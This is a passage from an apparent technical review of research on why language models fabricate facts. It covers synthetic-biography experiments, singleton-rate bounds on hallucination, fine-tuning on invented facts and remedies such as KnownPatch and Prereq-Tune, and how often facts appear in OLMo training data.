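The team searched only coarsely for the best settings in these experiments and describes the result as preliminary and specific to this task. In the simplified problem studied in *The emergence of sparse attention*, repeating one input more often also shortened the plateau but made learning slower in the long run. This fits the idea of using repetition only early in training.

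The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, may also affect how far learning about rare people lags behind. Zucchet and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer, on questions about synthetic biographies whose frequencies followed a power law, and found that Muon did better on the rare biographies.

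Mixing biographies with other text can delay learning far more than enlarging the population does. When biographies made up a small share of the training data, Gu and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially, or faster, with the inverse of that share. They did not measure confidence about unseen people, so we don't know whether overconfidence is delayed by the same amount.

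Zucchet and colleagues speculate that models trained on natural text go through similar plateaus for individual skills. If so, a model has probably learned to look up people in general long before it has seen much about any particular obscure person. It would then have left the plateau, where it was cautious, before it first reads about that person.

### Can the confidence gap reveal fabrications?

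Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model's hallucinations can be detected to some extent because it was less confident about unseen people. But they measured this gap in confidence as a difference between averages, and a detector has to judge individual answers. Suppose the average top probability is 95% for known people and 50% for unseen ones. If every unseen person gets about 50%, flagging answers below 80% catches all the fabrications. If half of them get 99% and the other half get 1%, the average is still 50%, but the same cutoff misses half of the fabrications. The study does not report how often a cutoff would classify an answer correctly.

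The averages may also understate the gap, because they cover all the tokens of an attribute value and usually only the first requires knowledge of the person. Once the model has written "Erasmus", it can complete the university's name even if the person is unfamiliar. A detector would probably do better with the probability of the first token alone.

Known and unseen names in the testbed come from the same generator, so the form of the names can't explain the gap. Tests on web-trained models lack this guarantee. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared famous athletes with invented ones in a family of Polish language models. The number of tokens in a name was enough to separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the tokenizer. A detector could therefore appear to recognize unfamiliar people when it was partly responding to the length of their names.

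Low confidence also does not distinguish an unseen person from a rare one. A model that has seen someone's biography 11 times may assign the right university only moderate probability. A confidence cutoff strict enough to block most fabricated answers would also block many correct answers about rare people. Uneven data should make this worse, because it leaves more of the known people only partly learned.

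It is also unclear how the gap changes as a model stores more people. Zucchet and colleagues expect that adding people to a network of the same size would make the internal representations of those people more alike, so the model would be worse at telling a new name from a stored one. They found little change when they gradually increased the population during training, but they leave a proper test to future work. Guo and Li's theorem is consistent with this prediction, since it implies that false claims overlap more with facts when there is less memory for each fact.

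Guo and Li's experiments also suggest that the training objective matters. When they gave facts more weight relative to false claims, their small transformers recognized more facts but also gave high scores to many more false claims. They recommend that training put more emphasis on rejecting false claims. Biography training puts no weight on recognizing unknown people, so the gap Zucchet and colleagues measured arose without any training to produce it. A model also trained on unfamiliar names, with "I don't know" as the correct continuation, might show a larger gap.

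## How often a fact appears and whether the predicted minimum holds

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model has to fabricate at close to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Miao and Kearns tested this by training models on datasets with different singleton rates and counting the false statements each model produced. In the February 2026 version of their study, fabrication rises with the singleton rate, but only about half as fast.

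### Film records with a chosen singleton rate

The main experiment trained bigram models on 10,000 film records of six items each. A bigram model chooses each item of a record from the item before it. To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns repeated each true record a number of times drawn from a Pareto distribution, which can make a few records far more common than the rest. They then sampled the training data from the collection with these repeats. A very uneven distribution leaves few singletons, because copies of the common records fill most of the sample.

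As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose in a roughly straight line from 0% to 50%. An earlier version of the study found a similar trend with Zipf distributions, in which frequency falls with rank. In that version, the trend was much weaker with Gaussian and Poisson distributions, which make most facts about equally common and gave singleton rates only between 70% and 90%.

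The narrow range is expected. If K facts are equally common and the training set has n draws, about e^(−n/K) of the draws are singletons. The earlier version drew 5,000 examples from 20,000 facts, which gives e^(−0.25), or 78%, no matter how many copies of each fact the collection holds. The weak trend in that version isn't evidence against the theory, because the singleton rate varied too little to show a clear trend.

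The theorem holds whenever its assumptions do, so an experiment can't refute it, but an experiment can test whether the singleton rate is a useful predictor of how often models fabricate. For bigram models, the singleton rate ranks the training sets correctly but is twice the actual fabrication rate.

### Why fabrication rises only half as fast

The theoretical minimum fabrication rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, a sampling term, and a term for the ratio of true to false statements. With 10,000 training records, the sampling term is 7 percentage points. The ratio term is close to zero because the items allow very many false combinations. At a singleton rate of 100%, a fabrication rate of 50% therefore satisfies the theorem only if miscalibration is at least 43 points.

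Miao and Kearns could measure miscalibration because they had set the true frequency of every record. They sorted statements into bins by the probability the model gave them, with each bin's lower limit at 90% of its upper limit. For each bin, they took the difference between the model's total probability and the true total. Miscalibration is half the sum of these differences. It rose with the singleton rate, so the predicted minimum rises more slowly than the singleton rate. They state that the slope is about one half but do not derive it.

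The way a bigram model works suggests that one half is not a general constant. The model fabricates when it reaches an item that several records share and continues with the wrong record. Suppose films A and B share only their director, and each record appears once, so the singleton rate is 100%. The model starts with an actor from film A, reaches the director, and then has an even chance of continuing with the genre and year of either film, so half of its statements are false. At the same singleton rate, 90% of its statements would be false if ten films shared the director, and none would be false if the films shared nothing, because the model would only reproduce the records.

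The same example shows why uneven frequencies help. If a is film A's share of the copies, the share of false statements is 2a(1 − a).

| Copies of film A | Copies of film B | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 44% |
| 11 | 1 | 15% |
| 11 | 11 | 50% |

When one record dominates, the model usually starts with it and usually continues with it. Copying every record equally changes nothing.

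The slope should also depend on the model. A model that predicted the genre from both the film and the director would always get it right. Miao and Kearns found that n-gram models with longer contexts generally fabricated less when other factors stayed the same. A model that used the whole record so far as context could avoid fabrication almost completely, even with a singleton rate of 100%, by reproducing its training data.

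The theorem allows this because reciting is a form of miscalibration. A bigram model exactly matches the frequency of each pair of items in its training data, but Kalai and Vempala define calibration over whole statements. The model gives zero probability to any pair it has not seen, so it gives zero probability to every true record about a new film and too much to the training records.

### Biographies in T5, GPT-2 and Gemini

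For their second test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2 models on 10,000 synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Both model families date from 2019, are small by current standards, and had already been trained on web text. The people in the biographies were invented, so this earlier training could not have supplied the answers, but it did teach the models English and included many real biographies. The experiment therefore tests how an existing model learns new facts, and its results may not apply to training from scratch.

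Miao and Kearns conclude from the two designs together that uneven data lowers the singleton rate and reduces fabrication. But in a training set of fixed size, a lower singleton rate also means fewer distinct facts and more exposures to many of them. Neural networks memorize repeated facts better, so fabrication would probably fall for that reason alone. The trend is consistent with the theorem but doesn't isolate its mechanism, which concerns facts missing from the training data.

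The earlier version of the study put more than 1,000 invented statements into the prompt of Gemini, a large Google model, and had it generate more, without training any neural networks. Each statement described a debate about a secret message found in a cave and included a ten-digit number and a random 16-byte string, so a new statement would practically never be true by chance. The fabrication rate therefore measured how often Gemini wrote something new instead of copying. This rate rose as the singleton rate went from 10% to 90% with Pareto frequencies, but showed no trend with Gaussian ones. A model that continues patterns in its prompt may well copy more when the prompt is repetitive, so this is weak evidence about the effects of training data.

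### Repeating a few examples on purpose

Since the predicted minimum falls as miscalibration rises, Miao and Kearns tried to reduce fabrication by deliberately miscalibrating models. Their method, *selective upweighting*, repeats some training examples. The added copies don't change which facts are missing from the original sample, so the relevant singleton rate stays the same and only the calibration changes.

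They first tried this on bigram models trained on 5,000 records. In the earlier version of the study, they added one extra copy of each of 312 records, then did the same for more and more records until every record had an extra copy. Miscalibration jumped with the first 312 and returned to its original level once all the records had been copied, as in the last row of the table above. In between, fabrication fell by up to half, and it fell most when the singleton rate was high.

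In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut fabrication by about 40%. Doing the same in the GPT-2 models increased fabrication. Repeating biographies early in training worked better for those models, but it reduced fabrication by only 8% to 10%.

Miao and Kearns explain the benefit by saying that repetition shifts probability toward statements the model is highly confident about and away from those it is unsure about, which are more often false. This fits the result for T5-Small but does not on its own explain why late repetition made GPT-2 worse. The theory doesn't rule out that outcome, because miscalibration lowers only the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate.

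Much of the gain in T5-Small may come from a change in which people the model generates biographies of. If 5% of the biographies appear ten times and the rest once, the repeated ones make up 50 of every 145 biographies in that phase, or about a third. If the model then generates biographies in these proportions and gets the repeated ones right, its fabrication rate would fall by about a third even if it were no more accurate about anyone else. A user who asked about a particular person would usually see no improvement.

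The accuracy results are consistent with this. The upweighted models were less accurate than the baseline without repetition, although the paper's conclusion describes the reduction as coming without a loss of accuracy. The significance tests in the main text compare calibration bins rather than fabrication rates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller GPT-2 gains are.

Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become biased toward the repeated facts. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They advise developers to check carefully which examples they repeat, but leave open whether choosing the examples deliberately works better than choosing at random.

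They also present the results as a reason to reconsider *deduplication*, the common practice of removing repeated text from training data. But developers remove duplicates to prevent overfitting, and the experiments covered only structured biographical facts. Too much repetition could make a model worse at tasks that depend on a rule, such as adding 17 and 38 or counting the letters in a word. These experiments don't show whether a modest amount would.

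### Miscalibration can also increase fabrication

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram experiment on a smaller scale. Each statement combined one of 40 people, one of 25 foods and one of 25 places, and they declared 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations true. They trained on 200 samples and counted the false statements among 3,000 generated ones. Adding ten copies of some training facts reduced fabrication only modestly, and more upweighting did not always reduce it further.

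They then added random noise to the count of every possible pair of items. This imitates *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single training example can influence a model. Fabrication rose steadily with the amount of noise. Unlike upweighting, which moves probability toward statements in the training data, noise moves some probability to pairs that the data never contained, and most statements with such pairs are false.

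Both interventions can make a model less calibrated, but they have opposite effects on fabrication. The Kalai-Vempala formula subtracts the size of the miscalibration, whatever its direction. A developer therefore can't expect to reduce fabrication just by making a model less calibrated.

The replication shows a tendency but does not test the bound. With 2,000 true statements and 23,000 false ones, the term 300 · (true statements / false statements) is about 26, or 2,600 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these models.

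Ramesh and colleagues observed a similar spreading of probability in GPT-J, a web-trained model with 6 billion parameters, when they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles with differential privacy. One test used articles about AI products and related topics that GPT-J had not seen in its original training. An automated checker rated 32.9% of the model's claims as correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after fine-tuning under the stricter of two privacy settings. The checker agreed only partly with human annotators, but the annotators also found more unsupported claims after private fine-tuning.

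### The knowledge graph seems to break the bound

Hron and colleagues' largest model misrecalled training triples only about 5% of the time after the longest training, although the singleton rate is 100% when counted by triple. This is compatible with the bound, which applies to fresh draws from the data source, not recall of training triples.

The singleton count is also misleading for this dataset because each training set contains only distinct triples, so 100% of them are singletons no matter how much of the graph the set leaves out. For questions drawn evenly from the graph, the missing mass is close to 1 for the 1% set, which leaves out about 99% of the graph. It is close to 0 for the full set, which leaves out little besides the 19,311 held-out triples, or about 0.003% of the graph.

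The held-out test is the closest available comparison for the 1% set because the team assigned subjects to it at random. Every model fabricated on at least half of the held-out triples. A model that misrecalls 5% of the training triples and fabricates on at least 50% of the rest would be wrong on at least 49% of questions drawn uniformly from the whole graph.

That is again about half the missing mass, but probably by coincidence. The bigram models fell below the singleton rate by reproducing their training data. The knowledge-graph models had to answer questions about new subjects, and they got some right because real facts are partly guessable. Kalai and colleagues' theorem accounts for this by lowering the predicted minimum. For a predicate with only two possible objects, and so only one wrong answer, it subtracts 200 percentage points, which leaves no minimum above zero.

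A fairer test would treat each kind of fact separately, whereas Hron and colleagues report an overall rate for held-out triples. Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact, each with its own singleton rate and its own miscalibration. One could then check whether the hallucination rate for dates of birth comes close to the predicted minimum while the rate for facts that are easier to guess stays below it. The models could also generate whole triples freely, as in the bigram experiment, whereas Hron and colleagues always supplied the subject and predicate.

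Long training also complicates the comparison because it eventually made the models fabricate more on held-out triples. If overconfidence caused this, the guaranteed minimum fabrication rate fell while the actual rate rose.

### The biography study lies outside the bound

In the biography study by Zucchet and colleagues, the singleton rate starts high and soon falls close to zero. The program keeps drawing from the same 64,000 people, so the formula e^(−n/K) applies, with n the number of biographies so far and K = 64,000.

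| Training steps | Average biographies per person | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16,000 | 32 | Effectively zero |

Uneven frequencies hardly change this. If the most common person appears twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, and so on, the singleton rate at the end of the default run is still only about 0.15%.

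For most of the run, the minimum predicted by the theorem is close to zero, yet nearly all the model's sampled answers about unseen people are false. Both can be true because the training program would never draw those people, however long it ran.

Kalai and colleagues assume that questions follow the training distribution. They call this assumption unrealistic and list a mismatch, or *distribution shift*, as a separate cause of errors. A singleton rate near zero is therefore little reassurance if users ask about people outside the training data. The theorem would cover unseen people only if an experimenter drew from a population so large, or so uneven, that some members were missing from training by chance.

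### How many exposures a fact needs

The theorem sets no minimum for misrecall, so only experiments can show how misrecall depends on the number of exposures. The biography studies compared only a few exposure counts. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li compared 100 with 1,000, and Zucchet and colleagues compared about 11 with 89 in their celebrity experiment. More exposures helped in both cases.

Ramesh and colleagues varied exposures more systematically, using invented facts of the form "the capital of [subject] is [object]". Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch for 15 epochs, or 15 to 900 times in total. They trained both a pretrained GPT-2 and one with random initial weights, using different amounts of privacy noise. They measured recall as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

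Without noise, the pretrained model recalled even facts it had seen only 15 times. At the lowest noise level, the model trained from scratch needed 30 repetitions per epoch, or 450 exposures, to recall a fact. For the pretrained model at that level, the paper gives 7 repetitions per epoch in one place and 30 in another, so it is unclear how much pretraining helped. With any more noise, the model trained from scratch learned none of the facts, even after 900 exposures.

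These thresholds are hard to apply to ordinary training. The paper gives no threshold for the model trained from scratch without noise, which would be the most useful comparison. There were only five facts at each frequency, so one or two unusual facts could shift a result. The runs were also very short, with 580 sentences per epoch and 8,700 in total, compared with about 2 million biographies in the default run of Zucchet and colleagues. A model with random initial weights may have failed because it had not yet learned to use the subject's name, in which case more exposures to other facts might have helped as much as more exposures to the same fact.

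## Invented facts taught to models already trained on web text

When researchers train a model from scratch, they know everything in its training data, but these models are small and are trained on little ordinary language. An intermediate design takes a model already trained on web text and trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on invented facts. Miao and Kearns used this design for their T5 and GPT-2 runs, and more recent studies have applied it to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

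Models already trained on web text can read questions and handle unfamiliar wording, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from poor language skills. Researchers can also check whether learning invented facts changes the models' answers to questions about real people and places.

The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the model learned before the experiment. The invented facts are usually built from parts it has already seen. In one dataset described below, the fictional people have English first names, Chinese surnames and degrees from real universities in ten countries. A web-trained model might favor Chinese universities for these people because of their surnames. This bias from the web text would look like overconfidence learned from the invented facts. Models trained as assistants may also decline to answer, so a drop in correct answers doesn't always mean more fabrication.

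### New people displace old ones

Zucchet and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they fine-tuned a model they had trained from scratch. After the default training run, they trained it only on biographies of new people, at a constant learning rate less than a tenth of the earlier peak. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model learned the new facts only with longer fine-tuning.

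This model has no way to abstain, so when it stops recalling an old fact, it gives a wrong one instead. For a while, it fabricates facts about many of the people it used to get right, as well as about the new ones. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the slow start partly to the model's overconfidence about unseen people, because it has to unlearn its confident wrong answers before it can learn the right ones.

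A common remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes some of the old data into the new. In runs with 4,000 new people, replay helped the model recover and reduced how much old knowledge it had lost by the end, but it did not prevent the early drop.

Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause this damage. In the celebrity experiment, fine-tuning on the less common people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a sudden loss elsewhere, so the damage comes from adding new names rather than from resuming training.

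Zucchet and colleagues considered two explanations for the rapid forgetting and slow learning. Training on new people might disrupt the attention patterns that bring information from a name to the answer, or it might corrupt the associations stored in the feed-forward layers. The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, which points to the stored associations. A small network without attention also forgot quickly and learned slowly when the team trained it on 8,192 random pairs and then on new ones.

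That second test is weaker than it looks because limited capacity could explain the forgetting in its small network, but is a less likely cause in the larger biography model. Each pair links a key to one of 30 values, so the pairs contain about 40,000 bits. The small network has 256 hidden neurons and roughly 25,000 to 33,000 weights, so it has to store more than one bit per weight. The biography model uses only about 4% of its estimated capacity.

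The model may retain some of the old facts. It still answered some questions about the original people correctly when its loss on them had risen almost to the no-knowledge baseline. In some runs, its performance on these people improved again after the initial drop, although it was not seeing their biographies.

### Questions about facts the model never learned

People usually fine-tune a web-trained model for purposes other than adding knowledge, such as teaching it to answer questions, but the examples may contain facts that the model doesn't know. A 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues found that models hallucinated more as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data rose.

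For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a web-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it on reworded biographies of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those and kept the other 1,000 for testing. The biographies left out the remaining 1,000 of the 3,000, who were unknown to the model until fine-tuning.

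The baseline model was trained only on questions about people who had appeared in its earlier training text. In each of four variants, the questions about one attribute were about the unknown people instead. Every model was tested on the same people, all of whom had appeared in the earlier text, so the wrong answers in the table's second and third columns are errors in recalling facts from that text.

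| Attribute with unknown people | Accuracy on that attribute, baseline | Accuracy on that attribute, variant | Accuracy on real questions, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by half or more, while accuracy on the other three fell only a little. The last column shows accuracy on 1,000 questions about real facts. The team chose questions that the model could originally answer at least some of the time. Fine-tuning on invented facts made the model worse on these questions, but the baseline scored only 19.9%, so most of the errors must have another cause, perhaps the earlier training on invented biographies.

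Dang and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as hallucination and do not count refusals separately. This is reasonable here because they started from models without assistant training, and every fine-tuning example supplied an answer.

The effect also occurred in larger models. The average relative drop on the affected attribute was 81% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for Qwen2.5-32B, against 50% for Llama-3.2-1B. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two larger models trained for one epoch instead of three and at half the learning rate. When the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on real facts it had not learned, the drop was 37% on the affected kind of fact and 7% on the general test.

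The damage persisted after the model had learned the new facts. The model could answer about half of the training questions about unknown people after 3 epochs and more than 95% after 20 epochs, but its accuracy on the affected attribute was still 48.5% below the baseline.

Dang and colleagues also varied the share of questions about one attribute that concerned unknown people. As that share rose, accuracy fell slowly at first if the remaining questions concerned known people, but much faster if the team removed those questions. They conclude that a small set of entirely unfamiliar facts does more harm than a larger set mixed with familiar ones. However, removing the questions about known people also leaves the model with far fewer examples about that attribute. At a 5% share, it would see one-twentieth as many, which might lower accuracy by itself.

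In another test, the team presented the questions as continuous text, as in pretraining. With few weight updates, accuracy on birth years fell only from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, it fell from 81.7% to 13.0%, and accuracy on majors fell from 54.5% to 1.3%, no better than guessing among the 50 options. Cutting the batch size from 16 to 1, which also increases the number of updates, had a similar effect. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that their model forgot a little more with each early update on new people.

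The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. The team fine-tuned models on reasoning questions about unknown people and then tested them on variants of those questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants that asked for something different in nearly the same words, but by only 6.7% on variants that asked for the same thing in different words. A test that uses the wording of the fine-tuning data will therefore overstate the overall damage to the model's knowledge.

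### Did attention change or not?

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to weaker attention to the person's name. Attention to the name was lower in models trained on unknown people, and it fell further as the share of unknown people rose. This appears to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, who found that attention was stable.

The findings may conflict partly because the teams used different baselines. Zucchet and colleagues compared a model with itself before fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models and report that training on known people increases attention to names. A model trained on unknown people could therefore show less attention to names than one trained on known people, even if its own attention had hardly changed. The biography model was also fine-tuned on the same kind of text as before, while the Qwen models were also learning to answer questions,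 which made their attention more likely to change.

To test whether changes in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that kept the output of the attention layers close to its value before fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered substantially on the affected attribute and on real questions. But attention to the names in the real questions fell even further than without the penalty, so a loss of attention to names cannot be the whole reason for the errors on those questions. A strong penalty also limits how much the model can change in general, which would protect old facts wherever the model stores them.

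The team's remedy, *KnownPatch*, is better evidence that the old facts survive. Most of its fine-tuning data concerns unknown people, but the last part concerns only known ones. When that last part made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known people. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well, so the order matters. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that did not appear in the last part. The model could not have relearned those facts from the final examples, so its weights must still have contained much of the information.

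### Recognizing a fact is easier than producing it

*The Future of Facts* measures this difference directly by asking models both to supply an answer and to judge a proposed one. One of the study's 150 invented facts is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The study fine-tuned eight web-trained models on ten rewordings of each fact. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Neither kind of test question appeared in training.

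All the models learned to verify answers before they could produce them. At some points in training, they verified facts well above chance while their own answers were almost all wrong. The training loss fell steadily through this period and did not reflect the gap. Most models closed the gap with more training, but the smallest Phi model never did.

Partial knowledge would explain this order. A model that has narrowed a person's major to ten of 100 candidates can reject about 91% of the wrong majors, but it is right only 10% of the time when it has to name the major. Guessing also works better for judging, because a random yes-or-no answer is right half the time.

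After further training on unrelated real facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and settled at a much higher level. Verification held up better in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model that suddenly fabricates more after fine-tuning may therefore still retain traces of the old facts. Zucchet and colleagues measured only how well their model predicted attribute values, so they could have missed similar traces.

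When *The Future of Facts* changed a fact by replacing the answer in all the training sentences, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. The new sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was wrong. A model used to check its own output may therefore fail to reject outdated facts.

The study tested commercial models for the same gap, using questions about events with different amounts of web coverage. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. This comparison is consistent with the controlled result but cannot establish the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each score appeared in the training data.

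### More exposure can favor a wrong answer

In the biography experiments, models recalled facts better after more exposures. But frequent exposure to one association can interfere with answering questions about something else. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 pairs of fictional people and three web-trained models of about 3 billion parameters.

Each training set had 40 sentences per person. In the most uneven version, 28 of the sentences about one person linked them to one institution, compared with 2 of the sentences about the other person. These numbers were reversed for a second institution. The remaining sentences stated neutral facts. The team trained only the last four transformer blocks and the final normalization layer. Training ran for two epochs, so the strongest association appeared 56 times and the weakest 4 times.

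The test prompt contained short biographies of both people and asked which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the correct answer depended on other facts in the prompt. The team measured how much more the model favored the wrong person when the institution was the one it had often seen with that person than when it was the one it had often seen with the right person.

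| Model | Effect with equal exposure | Effect with the most uneven exposure | Mean slope | Slopes of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.159 to 0.338 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.020 to 0.099 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 | 0.359 to 0.618 |

The slope, estimated from five levels, measures how much the effect increases as exposure goes from equal to most uneven. It was positive in all nine runs, so frequency influenced the choice in every model, though the size of this influence varied about tenfold between models with similar parameter counts.

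The effects are differences in log-probability per token of the person's name. A value of 0.564 means that switching institutions multiplies the wrong name's probability, relative to the right one's, by 1.76 per token. For Llama, the factor is only 1.07. These shifts in relative probability are not fabrication rates. A shift changes the most likely answer only if the two names were already close in probability, and we can't tell from the reported slopes how often that happened.

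The prompt supplied all the facts needed, so the experiment also doesn't test recall. It shows that associations learned in training can compete with information in the prompt. Tong and colleagues say that their continued training does not reconstruct the original pretraining. Because they changed only the last layers and used just 40 sentences per person, the slopes shouldn't be used to predict how strongly frequency in web text affects answers.

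### From invented facts to real ones

If fine-tuning on invented facts can make a model worse on real ones, invented data might also make it better. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones et al., 2023) was an early attempt that fine-tuned models on artificial tasks. It aimed to keep answers consistent with evidence in the prompt rather than to improve recall from the weights.

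Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) addressed recall in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. If a model has never read about John Estes but is fine-tuned to answer that he was born in 1987, it learns to give a plausible year for anyone it doesn't know, a problem that Dang and colleagues later measured. Liu and colleagues' method, Prereq-Tune, teaches the model the required facts before the task.

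It does this with two adapters. The first adapter trains on reworded statements of the facts. The team then freezes it and trains a second adapter on the task, such as writing biographies. If W stands for the original weights, K for the knowledge adapter and S for the skill adapter, the model uses

W + K + S during task training, and W + S afterwards.

K already supplies the facts, so S can reduce the loss by learning to retrieve them, and training does little to reward guessing. The team removes K after training, which also removes the invented facts. The method works only if S has learned to retrieve stored facts in general, including those in W.

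Invented people allow a stricter test. The team creates several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same person. For a fictional Avery Linwood, one adapter might contain only the birth year and another only the birthplace. The request for a biography is identical, but the correct response includes only the facts in the current adapter, so S cannot be right in both cases by memorizing one answer. Real people would not work because the original weights might already contain the fact that an adapter is supposed to lack.

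Liu and colleagues report that Prereq-Tune improved factuality more than existing methods in biographies, long answers to medical questions, and answers to short questions. They also found that a skill adapter trained only on fictional people could write biographies of real people, which is direct evidence that a remedy can transfer from invented facts to real ones.

Later experiments by Dang and colleagues support the central idea with a different method. Their baseline also learned its invented facts before it learned to answer questions about them, and it did better on real questions than any variant that was given new facts during fine-tuning. With KnownPatch at a 20% share, accuracy on real questions slightly exceeded the baseline's, although the final examples were all about invented people. Both remedies prevent or repair damage from fine-tuning, but the results don't show that a model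 can recall real facts it failed to store in pretraining.

For those facts, a model needs to abstain. Liu and colleagues extend their method by giving some invented facts few or no rewordings and changing the answers to questions about those facts to "I don't know". The model then trains on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar facts, which ordinary biography training lacks. But abstention learned for one kind of question may not carry over to another. *The Future of Facts* found that GPT-5.4 Nano, a small commercial model, refused most requests to supply little-covered facts but was less cautious when judging answers the user proposed.

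## Fabrication in web-trained models compared trend by trend

The testbeds link fabrication to how often a fact appears, how large the model is and how long it trains. These trends are harder to check in web-trained models because most developers don't publish their training data. The training data for OLMo and Pythia is public, so researchers can search it for the names in a question. Researchers can also ask a model about things that can't have been in its training data, such as software packages that nobody has published.

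### Facts that appear more often

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention the person, place or thing a question asks about. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, summarize the result as a strong correlation between this count and accuracy. Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into the pretraining of OLMo models. Each exposure made the model more likely to produce the fact, but part of the gain faded as training continued on other text.

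*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appear in an OLMo model's training text with how well the model recalls them in many languages. After 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the probability of correct recall correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. This means that going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The correlation is probably this strong because it comes from averages over many facts, so frequency may predict recall of any particular fact much less well.

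In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied entities that appear only once in the training text, the closest counterpart to the singletons of the statistical theory. They searched the training text of three OLMo 2 models for exact names, then chose some entities that occur often and others that occur exactly once. Another language model wrote multiple-choice questions from passages about these entities. For comparison, the team also asked about events after the models' release. To remove anything the models might still know, they dropped every question that any of the three models answered correctly in any of 11 attempts without seeing the options.

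| Model size | Accuracy on frequent entities | Accuracy on entities with one mention | Accuracy on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 36.4% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 43.8% |

The models are more accurate on more frequent entities, as expected from the testbeds. But accuracy on rare entities partly reflects guessing. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and the models beat that even on later events, which they could not have known about, presumably because they could rule out implausible options. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 15 points on entities with one mention and by 11 points on later events, so better guessing could explain much of the improvement on rare entities. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different questions and the filter made the later events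 unusually hard.

These results also show that real models fall short of the ideal algorithm of Kalai and colleagues, which memorizes every singleton. Even the largest OLMo 2 model chose a wrong option for about a third of the questions about entities mentioned once. Web-trained models therefore make errors on rare facts in their training data, in addition to the fabrications that the theorem covers. None of these studies compares the estimated singleton rate of a whole web corpus with the share of false statements, as Miao and Kearns did for film records.

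The frequency of a fact is also hard to define. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts mentions of an entity under any name separately from mentions under the exact name used in the question. It leaves out cases with a count of zero, because the software that links names to entities may have missed mentions. This makes sense for studying frequency, but the results therefore provide no evidence about fabrication.

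The direction in which a fact is stated also matters. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that OLMo models recognize a fact more readily when the subject is a frequent entity and the object a rare one. They may recognize that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but have trouble recognizing that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. The biography testbeds avoid this complication by always asking for an attribute of a named person.

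Frequency may matter less when the prompt contains the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model became at answering questions about the documents. The drop in performance was not clearly related to how often the original names occur in the training data (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). This test concerns reasoning over documents, so it doesn't contradict the results on recall.

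### Larger models misrecall less

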